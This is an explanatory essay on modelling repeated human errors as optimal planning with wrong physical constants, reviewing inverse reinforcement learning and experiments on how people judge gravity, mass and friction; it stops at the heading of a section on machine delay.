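# Misjudged gravity, friction and delay as a model of human error

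## What does it mean to act optimally under the wrong physics?

Some human errors repeat in the same direction. A driver keeps braking too late on ice, or a tennis player keeps hitting the ball into the net. One way to model such errors is to assume that the person plans well but has the wrong value for some physical quantity, such as gravity, friction, inertia or the delay before a machine responds. The driver, for example, knows that friction stops the car but misjudges how much there is. Neuroscientists use such models to explain why animals and people fall short of optimal performance, and roboticists use them to infer what someone operating a machine is trying to do.

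A made-up case shows the mechanics. A person has to slide a puck so that it stops on a target at distance $d$ = 2 m. Friction slows the puck at the rate $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is gravitational acceleration, so a puck launched at speed $v$ travels $v^2/(2\mu g)$ before it stops. The right launch speed is therefore

$$v = \sqrt{2 \mu g d}.$$

The real friction coefficient is 0.2, which calls for 2.80 m/s. The person believes it is 0.3 and launches at 3.43 m/s, which would be perfect if the belief were true. The puck stops at (0.3/0.2) · 2 = 3 m. (Nobody does this algebra in their head. The claim is only that the launches come out as if they had.)

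The same person's puck always stops at 1.5 times the target distance, so the miss is half a metre at 1 m and two metres at 4 m. With an unsteady hand, some launches go long and others fall short, and the average miss stays close to zero at every distance, though the scatter around it can still grow with distance. Neupärtl, Tatai and Rothkopf (2020), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about objects’ masses transfers to a visuomotor decision task*, had students slide simulated pucks by holding down a button, where a longer press meant a faster launch. Before the students had seen any puck move, the standard deviation of the press times was 0.297 s for the nearest third of the distances, 0.419 s for the middle third and 0.569 s for the farthest. Some of that spread probably reflects disagreement between students rather than unsteadiness within each one. A wrong constant therefore shows up in the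 signed average miss, which grows in proportion to distance. Noise can also produce a small average overshoot that grows this way, because travel depends on the square of the speed, but launch speeds that vary by 10% around the right value produce an average overshoot of only 1%, against 50% for the mistaken friction.

An observer who watches the launch knows that friction is 0.2 and assumes the person knows it too. Since 3.43 m/s is exactly the right speed for a target at 3 m, the observer concludes that the person was aiming for 3 m. This conclusion is false, even though the observer has the physics right. Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do, has this problem whenever it assumes people's beliefs are correct.

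### The parts of the model

The *state* $s$ is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. For a moving puck, it is the position and velocity. An *action* $a$ is what the person does, such as launching the puck at a certain speed. The *real dynamics*, $T^{\text{real}}(s'|s,a)$, give the actual probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The *internal dynamics*, $T_\phi(s'|s,a)$, give the probabilities the person expects, as implied by their actions. The subscript $\phi$ is a short list of *physics parameters*, the numbers in the dynamics, and a *misestimate* is the difference between one of these numbers and its real value. For the puck, $\phi$ has a single entry, 0.3, and the misestimate is 0.1.

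Neuroscience has a similar idea. In *Embodied sensorimotor control*, Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) describe the hypothesis that the brain contains forward models, which predict the next state from the current one and a copy of the command sent to the muscles. They identify the cerebellum as the likely site. The definition of internal dynamics doesn't depend on this hypothesis, because it requires only that the person's actions fit some set of expectations.

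The *reward* $R(s,a,s')$ describes numerically what the person is trying to achieve. Since actions have delayed effects, a planner also needs the *value function* $V(s)$, the total reward to expect from state $s$ onward, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The usual way to compute it is the Bellman equation, which Rawat and Rust (2026) set out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices. The equation gives the value of a state as the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. A person who followed this rule exactly would nearly always have one best action in each state and take it every time, but real people's choices vary. Economists usually explain this variation by assuming that the observer sees only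 part of what the person sees, so consistent choices look random.

The models of mistaken physics mostly use a softened rule, the *soft-optimal policy*, under which better actions are exponentially more likely than worse ones but never certain. (A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.) Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, gave the version that much of the later work builds on. With the internal dynamics written in, it has three lines:

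$$Q_\phi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T_\phi(\cdot|s,a)}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_\phi(s')\right]$$

$$V_\phi(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q_\phi(s,a)$$

$$\pi_\phi(a|s) = \frac{\exp Q_\phi(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q_\phi(s,a')}$$

The first line is the *soft Bellman equation*. $Q_\phi(s,a)$ is how good action $a$ looks in state $s$, averaged over the next states that the person *expects*. The second line combines these values for all the actions into the value of the state, and the best actions dominate the sum. The third line converts the action values into the probabilities that the person chooses each action. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning differs only in using $T^{\text{real}}$ in place of $T_\phi$.

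Suppose the person can launch the puck at four speeds, which really carry it 1, 2, 3 and 4 m, and the reward is minus five times the squared miss in metres. A person who believes the friction coefficient is 0.3 expects each launch to go two thirds as far as it really does.

| Launch speed | Real travel | Expected travel | Chance of choosing it, friction believed 0.3 | Chance of choosing it, friction known to be 0.2 |
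|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.98 m/s | 1 m | 0.67 m | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| 2.80 m/s | 2 m | 1.33 m | 9% | 98.7% |
| 3.43 m/s | 3 m | 2.00 m | 82% | 0.7% |
| 3.96 m/s | 4 m | 2.67 m | 9% | under 0.001% |

Both columns of probabilities come from the same reward and the same rule of choice. An observer who uses only the last column can explain repeated launches at 3.43 m/s only by assuming a different reward, that is, a different target position.

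A person sliding a puck can't correct it after letting go, but in most control tasks people see the result of each action and act again. The real dynamics determine each new state, while the person keeps choosing actions based on their internal dynamics. Reddy and colleagues simulated a user who steers a point to a target with arrow keys. Each key press changes the point's velocity, and the point then keeps moving, but the user acts as though each press shifted the point directly and left it still. The point swings back and forth around the target or runs off the edge of the area, even though every press is sensible given what the user expects it to do. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) propose the same kind of explanation for animals in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, and call such behaviour "rational but not optimal".

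### Other reasons for missing

Mistaken physics is one of several competing explanations of human error. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) helps compare them by sorting a range of human biases according to which term of the Bellman equation each one changes.

The model adds random noise to the person's choice of action. In Chan and colleagues' version, the probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, where $\beta$ is the rationality constant. At zero the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows their choices approach optimal. Reddy and colleagues have no separate $\beta$; the size of the rewards sets the noise level instead. In the puck example, lowering $\beta$ flattens the probabilities, but with correct beliefs the 2 m launch remains the most likely for any $\beta$ above zero. A soft-optimal policy already contains noise, so a model of mistaken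 physics that uses one combines noise with a wrong physical constant.

Short-sightedness can be modeled with a lower discount factor or a planning horizon of only a few steps. It has little effect on the puck task, which has one action and one payoff, because shrinking the payoff of every launch by about the same factor doesn't change which launch is best. In longer tasks, it can look like a mistake about physics. A pilot who plans only two seconds ahead brakes too late because the ground is not yet part of the plan, and a pilot who underestimates gravity also brakes too late, so a few crashes on video may not be enough to tell the two biases apart. They are still distinct mathematically. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, write them as two edits to the same soft Bellman update, one to the transition rule and one to $\gamma$.

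Misperceiving the current state is harder to distinguish from misjudging the physics. Someone who sees the target at 3 m when it stands at 2 m also launches at 3.43 m/s. If they overestimate every distance by half, their misses exactly match those of the person who misjudges friction. So do the misses of someone who has friction right but takes gravity to be 14.7 m/s² instead of 9.81. More slides on the same table would not distinguish these errors, but a different task might, such as asking the person to walk the distance with their eyes closed. Reddy and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the person sees the state correctly. Kwon and colleagues model perception separately, so that the person receives noisy observations and forms a belief about the state before acting.

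Even then, the two kinds of error can mix. In the standard account of state estimation that Almani and colleagues review, the brain predicts the next state with its forward model, then corrects the prediction using late, noisy sensory feedback. So a person with the wrong friction value will also be somewhat wrong about where a moving puck is now, until visual feedback corrects the estimate.

The remaining alternative explanation is that the person has a different goal. They may want the puck to stop at 3 m, or they may mind stopping short much more than going long. For a single launch, wanting 3 m fits as well as believing that the friction coefficient is 0.3. With several targets, the observer would have to claim that the person always wants the puck to travel 50% farther than the given target, which is odd but possible. How well such variety can separate beliefs from wants in general is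 a harder question.

A false belief about dynamics need not be a wrong constant. Chan and colleagues also model optimism by changing the transition rule so that each outcome is more likely the more the person would like it. An optimist's expectations therefore change with the goal. A wrong friction coefficient stays the same wherever the target is, and the physics-parameter account relies on this when it carries a belief over from one task to the next.

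### One number or thousands

The internal dynamics can in principle be anything. The most permissive choice is a table with a separate entry for every combination of state, action and next state. Reddy and colleagues used one for a simulated user on a 7-by-7 grid, with 49 states and four actions, one for each direction of movement. The table has 49 × 4 × 49 = 9,604 entries. The probabilities for each state and action must add up to 1, which leaves 9,408 free numbers, compared with a single free number for the puck.

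The table leaves open how the person is wrong. The simulated grid users misunderstood what their buttons did. One user's "left" might really move them down, and another's confusion differed from one part of the grid to the next. No friction coefficient can express that. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) has a similar example, a person who thinks that a robot can go through a wall and come out on the opposite side of the map. An analyst who fitted a friction value to that person's choices would still get a number, even though the belief is wrong about the form of the physics rather than the amount of friction.

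The table generalises badly. A friction value learned from slides of one to three metres implies a launch speed for five metres, because the same constant governs both. With a free-form table, behaviour in one part of the grid gives no information about the person's beliefs elsewhere, unless the analyst adds a further restriction. Reddy and colleagues added the restriction that the person expects only outcomes that some available action could really produce, so the unknown becomes which action the person *meant*. By the same count, this reduces the table to 49 × 4 × 4 = 784 entries, which is far fewer than before but still many more than a single friction value.

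For human players, the researchers kept the number of parameters small. Participants played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player sets a spacecraft down between two flags. The game's physics depends on seven settings, including engine power and game speed. Game speed affected how well the model worked far more than the other six, so the researchers varied it alone in their main comparison. They acknowledge that seven was about the limit and that more parameters would need stronger restrictions than the ones they had. In simulations with the same game, Hong and colleagues used a single number, the acceleration that a unit of engine power produces. As in the puck problem, the observer has to infer the position of the target, which here is the landing pad.

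Whether an error counts as a wrong constant or a wrong form depends on which family of equations the analyst writes down. Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics with adjustable coefficients for how much velocity carries over and for what a key press changes. The arrow-key user who ignores inertia can then be described by setting those coefficients to particular zeros and ones, even though that user seems to have a different theory of motion. A model with few parameters can capture quite strange beliefs if the analyst thought to include the right parameter.

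### What the model takes for granted

The account rests on three assumptions, and each can fail in a way that still produces a tidy estimate.

The analysis assumes that people have the form of the physics right. If they instead use a rule of thumb and launch twice as fast for a target twice as far, an analyst who fits the puck equation to those launches will infer a believed friction that doubles whenever the distance doubles. The analyst can detect this mistake only if the experiment includes more than one distance. In the first phase of Neupärtl and colleagues' experiment, before the students had seen any puck move, the evidence slightly favoured such a proportional rule over the correct square-root rule, with a Bayes factor of 1.88 (the data were 1.88 times as probable under the proportional rule). Once the students could watch the pucks slide, the evidence favoured the square-root rule,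 with a Bayes factor of 9.71.

It also assumes that the belief is stable. Reddy and colleagues defend this for people who have had some practice with a machine and still find it unintuitive. That seems fair, but it covers a narrower group than people in general. Neupärtl and colleagues' students settled into steady performance after about six trials with feedback, so a friction or mass estimate that averages over early and late trials may not describe any student at any point. The belief may also depend on how the question comes up. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* describes a study in which people reasoned wrongly about friction in the abstract but correctly when they imagined pushing the object themselves. If that holds widely, a constant measured with pencil and paper may be the wrong one for predicting how people physically handle objects.

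Finally, the person has to plan nearly as well as their internal dynamics allow. Reddy and colleagues point out that someone might know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full one takes too much thought. The fitted constant would then describe the simpler version, not the person's belief, and telling them the true value would change nothing. Caution can also be mistaken for a wrong belief. Neupärtl and colleagues found that their students' presses were best fitted by a model in which the students allowed for their own unsteadiness and treated large misses as disproportionately bad, which can mean aiming a little short. A person who knows that friction is 0.2 and deliberately aims 10% short launches at the same speed as someone who believes that friction is 0.18 and aims at the target.

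## Which constants do people get wrong when objects fall and slide?

The person in the puck example overestimated friction by half. Psychologists have looked for similar mistakes in real people, most closely for gravity. The results depend a good deal on whether people judge a falling object by eye or try to hit it.

### Picking the gravity that looks right

Asking people for the value of gravity would mostly test what they remember from school. Intara and Gureckis, in *Estimating Intuitive Physical Parameters Using Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, instead showed people pairs of short animations and asked which looked more natural. In each animation, one or two balls, drawn to look like basketballs about 25 cm across, dropped onto a tilted ramp and bounced. The two animations in a pair had the same ramp and the same starting positions, and only gravity differed. A sampling algorithm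 chose which gravities to show:

1. The program holds a current value of gravity, say 8 m/s².
2. It draws a proposal at random from a bell curve centred on the current value. When the experiment was about the strength of gravity, this curve had a standard deviation of 4.3 m/s², so the proposal might be 11 m/s².
3. The participant watches both animations at least twice and picks the more natural one.
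4. The chosen value becomes the current value, and the program draws a new proposal around it.

The sequence of current values is the "Markov chain" in the method's name. After enough rounds it spends most of its time at gravities that look natural to the participant. The proof needs an assumption about how people choose. Let $p(x)$ stand for how natural gravity $x$ looks, and suppose that a person who sees $x$ and $x'$ side by side picks $x'$ with probability

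$$A(x \to x') = \frac{p(x')}{p(x) + p(x')},$$

so that a value that looks twice as natural wins two times out of three. It follows that

$$p(x)\,A(x \to x') = \frac{p(x)\,p(x')}{p(x)+p(x')} = p(x')\,A(x' \to x).$$

If the chain visits each value in proportion to $p$, it moves from $x$ to $x'$ as often as it moves back, so it keeps visiting values in that proportion. The values it visits are then a sample from the participant's sense of what looks right. Nobody follows this choice rule exactly, but the method only needs people to follow it roughly.

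Early values in a chain still reflect its starting point, so each participant ran two chains on alternate trials, one starting low and one starting high. The researchers excluded anyone whose chains had not crossed within 20 pairs of trials, who failed attention checks, or who picked the same side more than 70% of the time. For everyone else, they discarded the first 20 pairs and kept the last 30.

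The researchers first tested the method on the direction of gravity, which people surely know. The chains started 11.5° to one side of vertical and 22.9° to the other. The pooled values for the 30 participants they analysed had a median of 0.14°, a mean of 1.92° and a standard deviation of 13.8°. Random choices would have produced a standard deviation of about 46°, according to the researchers' formula for chance. Every participant chose the animation with gravity closer to vertical more than half the time.

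The second experiment kept gravity vertical and varied its strength, with chains that started at 4.3 and 14.9 m/s². The 35 analysed participants chose values with a median of 14.5 m/s² and a mean of 16.2 m/s². The real value is 9.81 m/s². The standard deviation was 8.6 m/s², or 40% of what random choice would produce, so choices were less consistent than for direction, where the figure was 30%. The 95% interval ran from 4.2 to 36.1 m/s², which includes the real value.

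People seem to expect gravity to be almost 50% too strong, but someone who has gravity right and misjudges the size of the scene would make the same choices. A marble and a basketball both fall about 5 cm in the first tenth of a second, which is three times the width of the marble but only a fifth of the width of the basketball. If an animator draws both balls 100 pixels wide, the marble has to fall 300 pixels in that time and the basketball 20. The fall that looks right to a viewer therefore depends only on the ratio of the gravity they expect to the width they believe the ball has. Someone who picks 14.5 m/s² for a 25 cm ball may expect gravity to be that strong, or may expect 9.81 m/s² and think the ball is 17 cm wide.

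A third experiment, with 29 analysed participants, tried to separate these explanations. Half saw a large ball bouncing in a gym, and half saw a small ball bouncing on a desk. The ball took up the same number of pixels in both scenes. Participants also estimated the ball's size. The researchers calculated the correct on-screen gravity from the average estimate in each scene, and rescaled each person's choices to allow for their own estimate.

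| Scene | Correct gravity (pixels per frame²) | Median choice | Mean choice | Median relative to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym, large ball | 0.51 | 1.43 | 2.30 | 2.8 times |
| Desk, small ball | 1.47 | 2.36 | 2.60 | 1.6 times |

This correction did not remove the excess, so misjudged size is probably not the only cause. The two ratios also differ, which counts against the idea of a mistaken constant, because a group that applied one wrong value of gravity to both scenes would be off by the same factor in each. The correct on-screen gravity was 2.9 times as high for the desk as for the gym, but the median choice was only 1.65 times as high. Participants may have partly adjusted to the scene and partly kept to a speed that looks right on a screen.

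Some of the excess may come from the procedure. The chains in the third experiment started at random points between 0 and 3.46 pixels per frame², so the average start was more than three times the correct value for the gym but only slightly above the correct value for the desk. In the first experiment, the retained values still depended slightly on where the chains had started, and a similar effect here would inflate the gym result most. Errors also have more room above the correct value than below it. A participant who can't tell strong gravity from very strong gravity will still reject a ball that barely falls, so choices between values that look the same tend to push the chain upwards.

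Intara and Gureckis claim only that their participants overestimated gravity "if anything", since the 95% intervals for both scenes include values below the correct one. They also cite experiments by Vicovaro and colleagues (2019) and Gravano and colleagues (2017) in which people expected objects to fall more slowly than they do.

### Hitting a falling ball

Suppose someone really believed gravity was 14.5 m/s² and tried to catch a ball dropped from 1.5 m above their hand. The fall takes $t = \sqrt{2h/g}$, which is 0.55 s at 9.81 m/s² and 0.45 s at 14.5 m/s². They would close their hand a tenth of a second early, with the ball still 49 cm above it. People who made this mistake would miss nearly every ball, but most people can catch.

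La Scaleia, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2020), in *Visuomotor Interactions and Perceptual Judgments in Virtual Reality*, collected both kinds of response on the same trials. Sixteen people sat in a life-size virtual laboratory where a ball rolled down a gentle slope, fell off the end and passed through a box. They tried to hit the ball with a hand-held rod as it came out, then said whether its motion had looked natural. The researchers set gravity separately for the rolling and the falling. Negative timing errors in the table mean the hit came too early.

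| Gravity while rolling | Gravity while falling | Trials rated natural (median) | Timing error | Timing error if the ball had fallen at 9.81 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 83.3% | −0.014 s | −0.014 s |
| Half | Half | 66.7% | −0.089 s | −0.002 s |
| Double | Double | 26.8% | +0.047 s | −0.011 s |
| Normal | Half | 58.3% | −0.085 s | −0.017 s |
| Normal | Double | 41.7% | +0.059 s | −0.014 s |

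The last column compares each swing with the path the ball would have taken under real gravity, and every average in it is within 0.02 s of zero. The participants swung as though the ball would accelerate downward at 9.81 m/s², however it had just moved on the slope. In the second and third rows, they saw the ball roll for 0.8 to 3.2 s, which was evidence that gravity was unusual, but they didn't use it. Hiding the ball inside the box made no significant difference either. That is less surprising, because the ball fell to the lower edge of the box in only 0.17 to 0.35 s, and visual information takes 0.1 to 0.2 s to affect the hand.

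Ratings of naturalness also peaked at real gravity, unlike the choices in the ramp animations. When participants accepted a wrong gravity, they tended to accept weak gravity more than strong. La Scaleia and colleagues think that judgments come close to real physics when the scene gives a clear sense of scale, as their virtual room did with its furniture, human figure and true dimensions. Hitting the ball may also have helped, since participants rated a ball as more natural when they had timed their hit better. But better timing can't explain the lean towards weak gravity, because participants timed their hits worse at half gravity than at double.

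### Gravity as a strong prior

In Jörges and López-Moliner (2017), in *Gravity as a Strong Prior*, the explanation is Bayesian. A *prior* is what a person expects before looking, and the person combines it with what they see, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. If both have a bell-shaped spread, the combined estimate of gravity is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{g_{\text{seen}}/\sigma_{\text{seen}}^2 + g_{\text{prior}}/\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2}{1/\sigma_{\text{seen}}^2 + 1/\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2}.$$

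People are bad at seeing acceleration, so $\sigma_{\text{seen}}$ is large. A lifetime on Earth should make $\sigma_{\text{prior}}$ small. When both are true, the estimate stays near the prior almost regardless of what the object does. Some of the prior develops early. In a study by Kim and Spelke that the review cites, infants expected falling objects to speed up at seven months but not at five.

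Three years later, Jörges and López-Moliner (2020), in *Determining mean and standard deviation of the strong gravity prior through simulations*, tried to quantify the prior. Nine people watched a virtual tennis ball fly in an arc and vanish partway, and clicked when they thought it had dropped back to its starting height. Gravity ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 times the Earth's. A model in which everyone used exactly 9.81 m/s² predicted the average clicks well when the ball vanished early, but people clicked later than predicted when it vanished late. The researchers attributed the late clicks to a known illusion rather than a belief in weaker gravity. People who follow a moving object with their eyes see it as moving at about 80% of its real speed. Adding this illusion to the model, with gravity still at 9.81 m/s², cut its overall prediction error by about a quarter.

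To find the width of the prior, they simulated how scattered the clicks would be for different widths and kept the best match, a standard deviation of about 2 m/s². They regard this as an upper bound, because any scatter they failed to attribute to the eyes or the hand was counted as part of the prior's width. It is also too wide for their theory to fit the average clicks. They take the smallest difference in acceleration that people reliably notice to be about 30%, which by their conversion method gives a $\sigma_{\text{seen}}$ of about 4.4 m/s². For a ball that falls at 0.7 times Earth gravity, or 6.9 m/s², the formula gives an estimate of 9.3 m/s². What people saw should therefore have shifted their average clicks somewhat, but it didn't. Either the prior is narrower than 2 m/s² or people don't combine expectation and sight by this formula, and Jörges and López-Moliner leave both possibilities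 open.

Even at its widest, this prior has about a quarter of the spread of the choices in the ramp animations. Its centre is also a little uncertain. Air resistance makes real objects fall with less than 9.81 m/s² of acceleration, and Jörges and López-Moliner discuss a proposal that the prior is centred slightly below that value for this reason. They point out that the same findings would also fit a fixed expectation about gravity combined with a separate, adjustable one about drag, which has the advantage of working for sideways motion too. Data on vertical falls alone can't easily distinguish between these two explanations.

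### When the right constant becomes wrong

A fixed belief that gravitational acceleration is about 9.81 m/s² is accurate on Earth but badly wrong in orbit, where a released ball drifts at constant speed. Jörges and López-Moliner describe an experiment in which McIntyre and colleagues (2001) tested astronauts on a space shuttle mission. A ball moved down towards the astronaut's hand at a steady 0.7, 1.7 or 2.7 m/s. The task was easy enough that the astronauts caught the ball, but they started moving earlier relative to its arrival than they did on Earth.

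A hypothetical distance of 30 cm from ball to hand shows how large the effect could be. A ball moving at a constant 0.7 m/s arrives in 0.43 s, but someone who assumes it accelerates at 9.81 m/s² would expect it in 0.19 s. At 2.7 m/s, the two times are 0.11 s and 0.09 s. The mistake matters most for slow balls because the imagined acceleration has longer to act on them.

The astronauts did the task on the third, ninth and fifteenth days of the flight. Their movements became smoother, but they still started too early in the last session. *Visual gravitational motion and the vestibular system in humans* points out that this is odd if people rely only on watching the ball, because vision measures constant speed reliably and people don't have this trouble with objects that move horizontally.

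On the ground, people seem to adapt faster, though perhaps not by changing the constant. Zago and colleagues had participants punch a real ball that dropped behind a screen while the screen showed it descending at constant speed. Participants improved for five or six trials, then levelled off below their performance with normal falls. *Gravity and Known Size Calibrate Visual Information to Time Parabolic Trajectories* describes the same pattern of quick but incomplete adaptation. If practice had lowered the participants' believed gravity, they should have become late for balls that fell normally, and they didn't. They may instead have learned to hold back their punch until about 0.12 s before the ball arrived, which fits the data. This is roughly the shortest delay the nervous system allows, and it leaves less time for a wrong prediction to cause errors. An analyst who fitted a gravity value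 to the later trials alone would conclude that the participants' belief had improved, when they may only have changed tactics.

Baurès and colleagues objected that the set-up misled people about how exact their timing had to be. At the slowest speed, people appeared to have 0.214 s to hit the ball, judging by the image, but they had only 0.024 s to hit the real one. Zago and colleagues replied that people still punched too early at the highest speed, where this gap almost disappeared. That seems to answer the objection as far as the early punches are concerned, but the mismatch could still explain part of why participants stopped improving.

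Other evidence suggests that the expectation is less rigid than the shuttle results imply. Senot and colleagues found that people in the weightless phases of aeroplane flights along steep arcs expected descending balls to slow down and rising balls to speed up, as if gravity had reversed. The most likely reason is that each weightless phase follows a phase of extra-strong gravity, and the inner ear responds to the sudden change as though it were an upward pull. *Realizing the gravity of the simulation* reports that people who adapt to simulated low gravity change how they prepare their movements. Signals from the body and some kinds of practice can therefore shift what people expect, although two weeks in orbit did not bring the astronauts' timing back to normal.

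Focus on Belgium's *In space, the brain continues to anticipate gravity* (2026) reports that a UCLouvain team led by Philippe Lefèvre also found that astronauts still gripped objects more tightly than necessary after several months on the International Space Station, as though they expected the objects to fall. Nautilus' *The Ghost of Microgravity in Astronauts’ Brains* attributes a tight grip in weightlessness to caution, because an object that slips away can hit equipment or crew. Grip strength alone can't show which explanation is right. Early catching is better evidence for a wrong constant, since it's hard to see what an astronaut gains by reaching for a ball too soon.

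### Inertia and impetus

Mass measures inertia, an object's resistance to changes in its motion. An arm in orbit has no weight to hold up, but it keeps its full mass and takes just as much force to speed up as on Earth. *Kinematic signatures in reaching movements during spaceflight* presents evidence that people underestimate their own body's mass in orbit. This would explain why astronauts reach more slowly there than on Earth, even when straps hold them in place. Someone who takes their arm to have 80% of its real mass applies only 80% of the force they need, so the arm accelerates 20% less than they planned. The main rival explanation is again that astronauts slow down on purpose, out of caution.

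The best-known mistake about inertia concerns the path of a moving object, not the value of its mass. Around 1980, McCloskey, Caramazza and Green showed people a drawing of a spiral tube and asked them to draw the path of a ball after it left the open end. The ball goes straight, but many people, including some who had studied physics, drew it continuing to curve. The researchers concluded that people hold something like the pre-Newtonian theory of *impetus*, in which setting an object moving gives it an inner push that keeps it going for a while. In this case, the impetus would keep the ball moving along a curve.

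No choice of constants reproduces that drawing. Suppose that the tube lies flat on a table and an object slides out of it with velocity $\mathbf{v}$. Gravity pulls straight down into the table, and friction pulls directly backwards, so

$$m\frac{d\mathbf{v}}{dt} = -\mu m g \frac{\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|}.$$

The change in velocity always points along the line of travel, so the object slows down but never turns, whatever the values of $\mu$, $m$ and $g$. A curved path would require adding to the equation a sideways force that depends on how the object was moving before it left the tube. The state would then have to include part of the object's history as well as its position and velocity.

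The popular belief that heavy objects fall faster than light ones is also an error of form, because it makes gravitational acceleration depend on mass, and no single value of $g$ can express that. La Scaleia and colleagues note that people catching falling balls time their movements the same way over a wide range of masses, so the belief doesn't seem to affect how they catch.

Intara and Gureckis also mention the possibility that people expect force to determine speed rather than acceleration. A dropped ball would then fall at constant speed, and a drop from four times the height would take four times as long instead of twice as long. Changing $g$ rescales all the falling times by the same factor, so it can't change the ratio between them. Their software can simulate laws with a different form, but the three experiments varied only the direction and strength of gravity.

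### Sliding pucks with unknown masses

The button-press experiment by Neupärtl and colleagues comes closest to the puck example, and adds mass to it. With a given launch speed, mass makes no difference to how far a puck slides. In the experiment, however, holding down the button applied a constant force $F$, so the same press gave a heavier puck less speed. The right press time for a distance $\Delta x$ was

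$$T = \frac{m}{F}\sqrt{2\mu g\,\Delta x}.$$

The analysis used data from sixteen students, who aimed pucks at a target between one and five metres away. In the first 50 trials, the screen went black as soon as they let go of the button. They then had 200 trials in which they could watch the puck slide, using two visibly different pucks. Nobody told them what the pucks weighed. One group practised with pucks of 1.5 and 2.0 kg, the other with 2.0 and 2.5 kg. Over these 200 trials, the average miss fell from 1.76 m in the first eight to 0.89 m in the last eight.

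The students then got a new puck that they couldn't watch slide. It weighed 2.5 kg for the group used to light pucks and 1.5 kg for the group used to heavy ones. The average miss rose to 2.87 m. The students' press times were similar to those they had used for the two familiar pucks. The match was almost exact in the group used to heavy pucks and looser in the other.

Here the mistaken constant is the puck's mass, and the experimenters controlled the direction of the error. A student who presses for a believed mass $m_b$ sends the puck $(m_b/m)^2$ times the target distance. Someone who expects 1.75 kg, the average of the two light pucks, sends the 2.5 kg puck only about half the target distance, while someone who expects 2.25 kg sends the 1.5 kg puck 2.25 times the target distance. At the average target distance of 3 m, the misses are about 1.5 m short and 3.75 m long. These average about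 2.6 m, close to the measured 2.87 m, though the calculation leaves out scatter in the presses.

The students next watched a film of 24 simulated collisions between the new puck and the familiar ones. The simulation left out friction, so the film could show how the masses compared but not how the new puck slides. When the students went back to launching that puck, still without seeing where it went, the group with the heavy new puck pressed longer and the group with the light one pressed for less time. The average miss fell to 1.63 m. The students had learned something about relative mass by watching and used it in a different task, as one would expect if mass is a separate quantity in their internal dynamics and not just part of a habit of pressing.

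The experiment provides much less information about friction, even though every slide depended on it. Press times determine only the combination $m\sqrt{\mu g}/F$. A student who believes that friction is 21% too high presses for exactly as long as one who believes that the mass is 10% too high. The researchers held friction, gravity and force fixed in their model and attributed whatever remained to mass. Comparing pucks on the same surface avoids the problem for mass *ratios*, because the shared terms cancel, but it cannot detect a general misjudgement of friction.

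The mass estimates also depended on how much the researchers assumed the students minded misses of different sizes. The best-fitting rule counted misses in proportion to the square of their size, and it gave inferred masses closest to the real ones. If the researchers had assumed that every miss counted the same, or in simple proportion to its size, they would have inferred from the same presses that the students were more mistaken about mass.

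### Right laws, uncertain perception

Many apparent mistakes about mass may not come from a wrong constant. Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths developed the *noisy Newton* account for judgments about colliding objects. It holds that people apply the correct laws to uncertain perceptions and use prior expectations to fill in what they can't see clearly. Uncertain perception can produce errors that don't cancel out, unlike the misses caused by an unsteady hand in the puck example, which mostly did.

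Suppose a person watches two pucks collide, one three times as heavy as the other. The person expects unfamiliar pucks to weigh about the same. If their view of the collision is as uncertain as that expectation, their best estimate of the mass ratio is halfway between 1 and 3 on a logarithmic scale, which is $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7. Even over many collisions, they will underestimate the difference on average if they judge each one separately. An analyst who ignored the uncertainty would conclude that this person doesn't know how mass affects collisions.

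A clearer view would show whether the error comes from uncertain perception or a wrong law. If the uncertainty in what the person sees falls to a fifth of its former size, the estimate rises to about 2.9, close to the truth. A wrong law would produce the same error however clearly the person saw. The direction of the error also depends on the puck's weight, since a puck that is lighter than expected looks heavier than it is, and one that is heavier than expected looks lighter.

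Neupärtl and colleagues say the noisy Newton account explains biases in judgments of mass, and why people do worse with still pictures than with moving scenes, where they can see speeds. It also fits the results on falling balls, because a precise expectation of Earth gravity combined with poor vision for acceleration amounts to a noisy Newton model with an unusually strong prior. It is less able to explain why people draw curved paths for a ball leaving a spiral tube. Someone applying Newton's laws would have no reason to draw a curve beyond the tube's end, even if they saw the tube poorly. Defenders of the account attribute some such failures to shortcuts in mental simulation, while others think people use a separate kind of reasoning for these questions. Adding shortcuts makes the account fit more of the data but also makes it harder to refute.

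### Errors with a consistent direction

People make a consistent error about the strength of gravity only when it differs from Earth's. When they try to hit or catch a descending object, they act too early if gravity is weak or absent and too late if it is strong. Both errors suggest that they assume a value near 9.81 m/s². When people judge by eye, their errors are less consistent. They preferred strong gravity in the ramp animations, tolerated weak gravity better than strong in the virtual laboratory, and expected slow falls in the earlier studies that Intara and Gureckis cite. People show no clear bias about the direction of gravity.

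Errors about a puck's mass depend on the pucks a person has just handled, so they can be overestimates or underestimates. The underestimate of body mass in orbit may prove consistent, if further work can rule out caution as the cause. These experiments don't show which way people misjudge friction, because none of them isolates it.

A modeller guessing the direction of someone's mistake would therefore do better to ask what that person is used to than to assume that people generally overestimate gravity or underestimate mass. The astronauts reached for the ball as they would have on Earth, and the students pressed the button as they had for the previous pucks.

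## Do people misjudge how slowly a machine responds?

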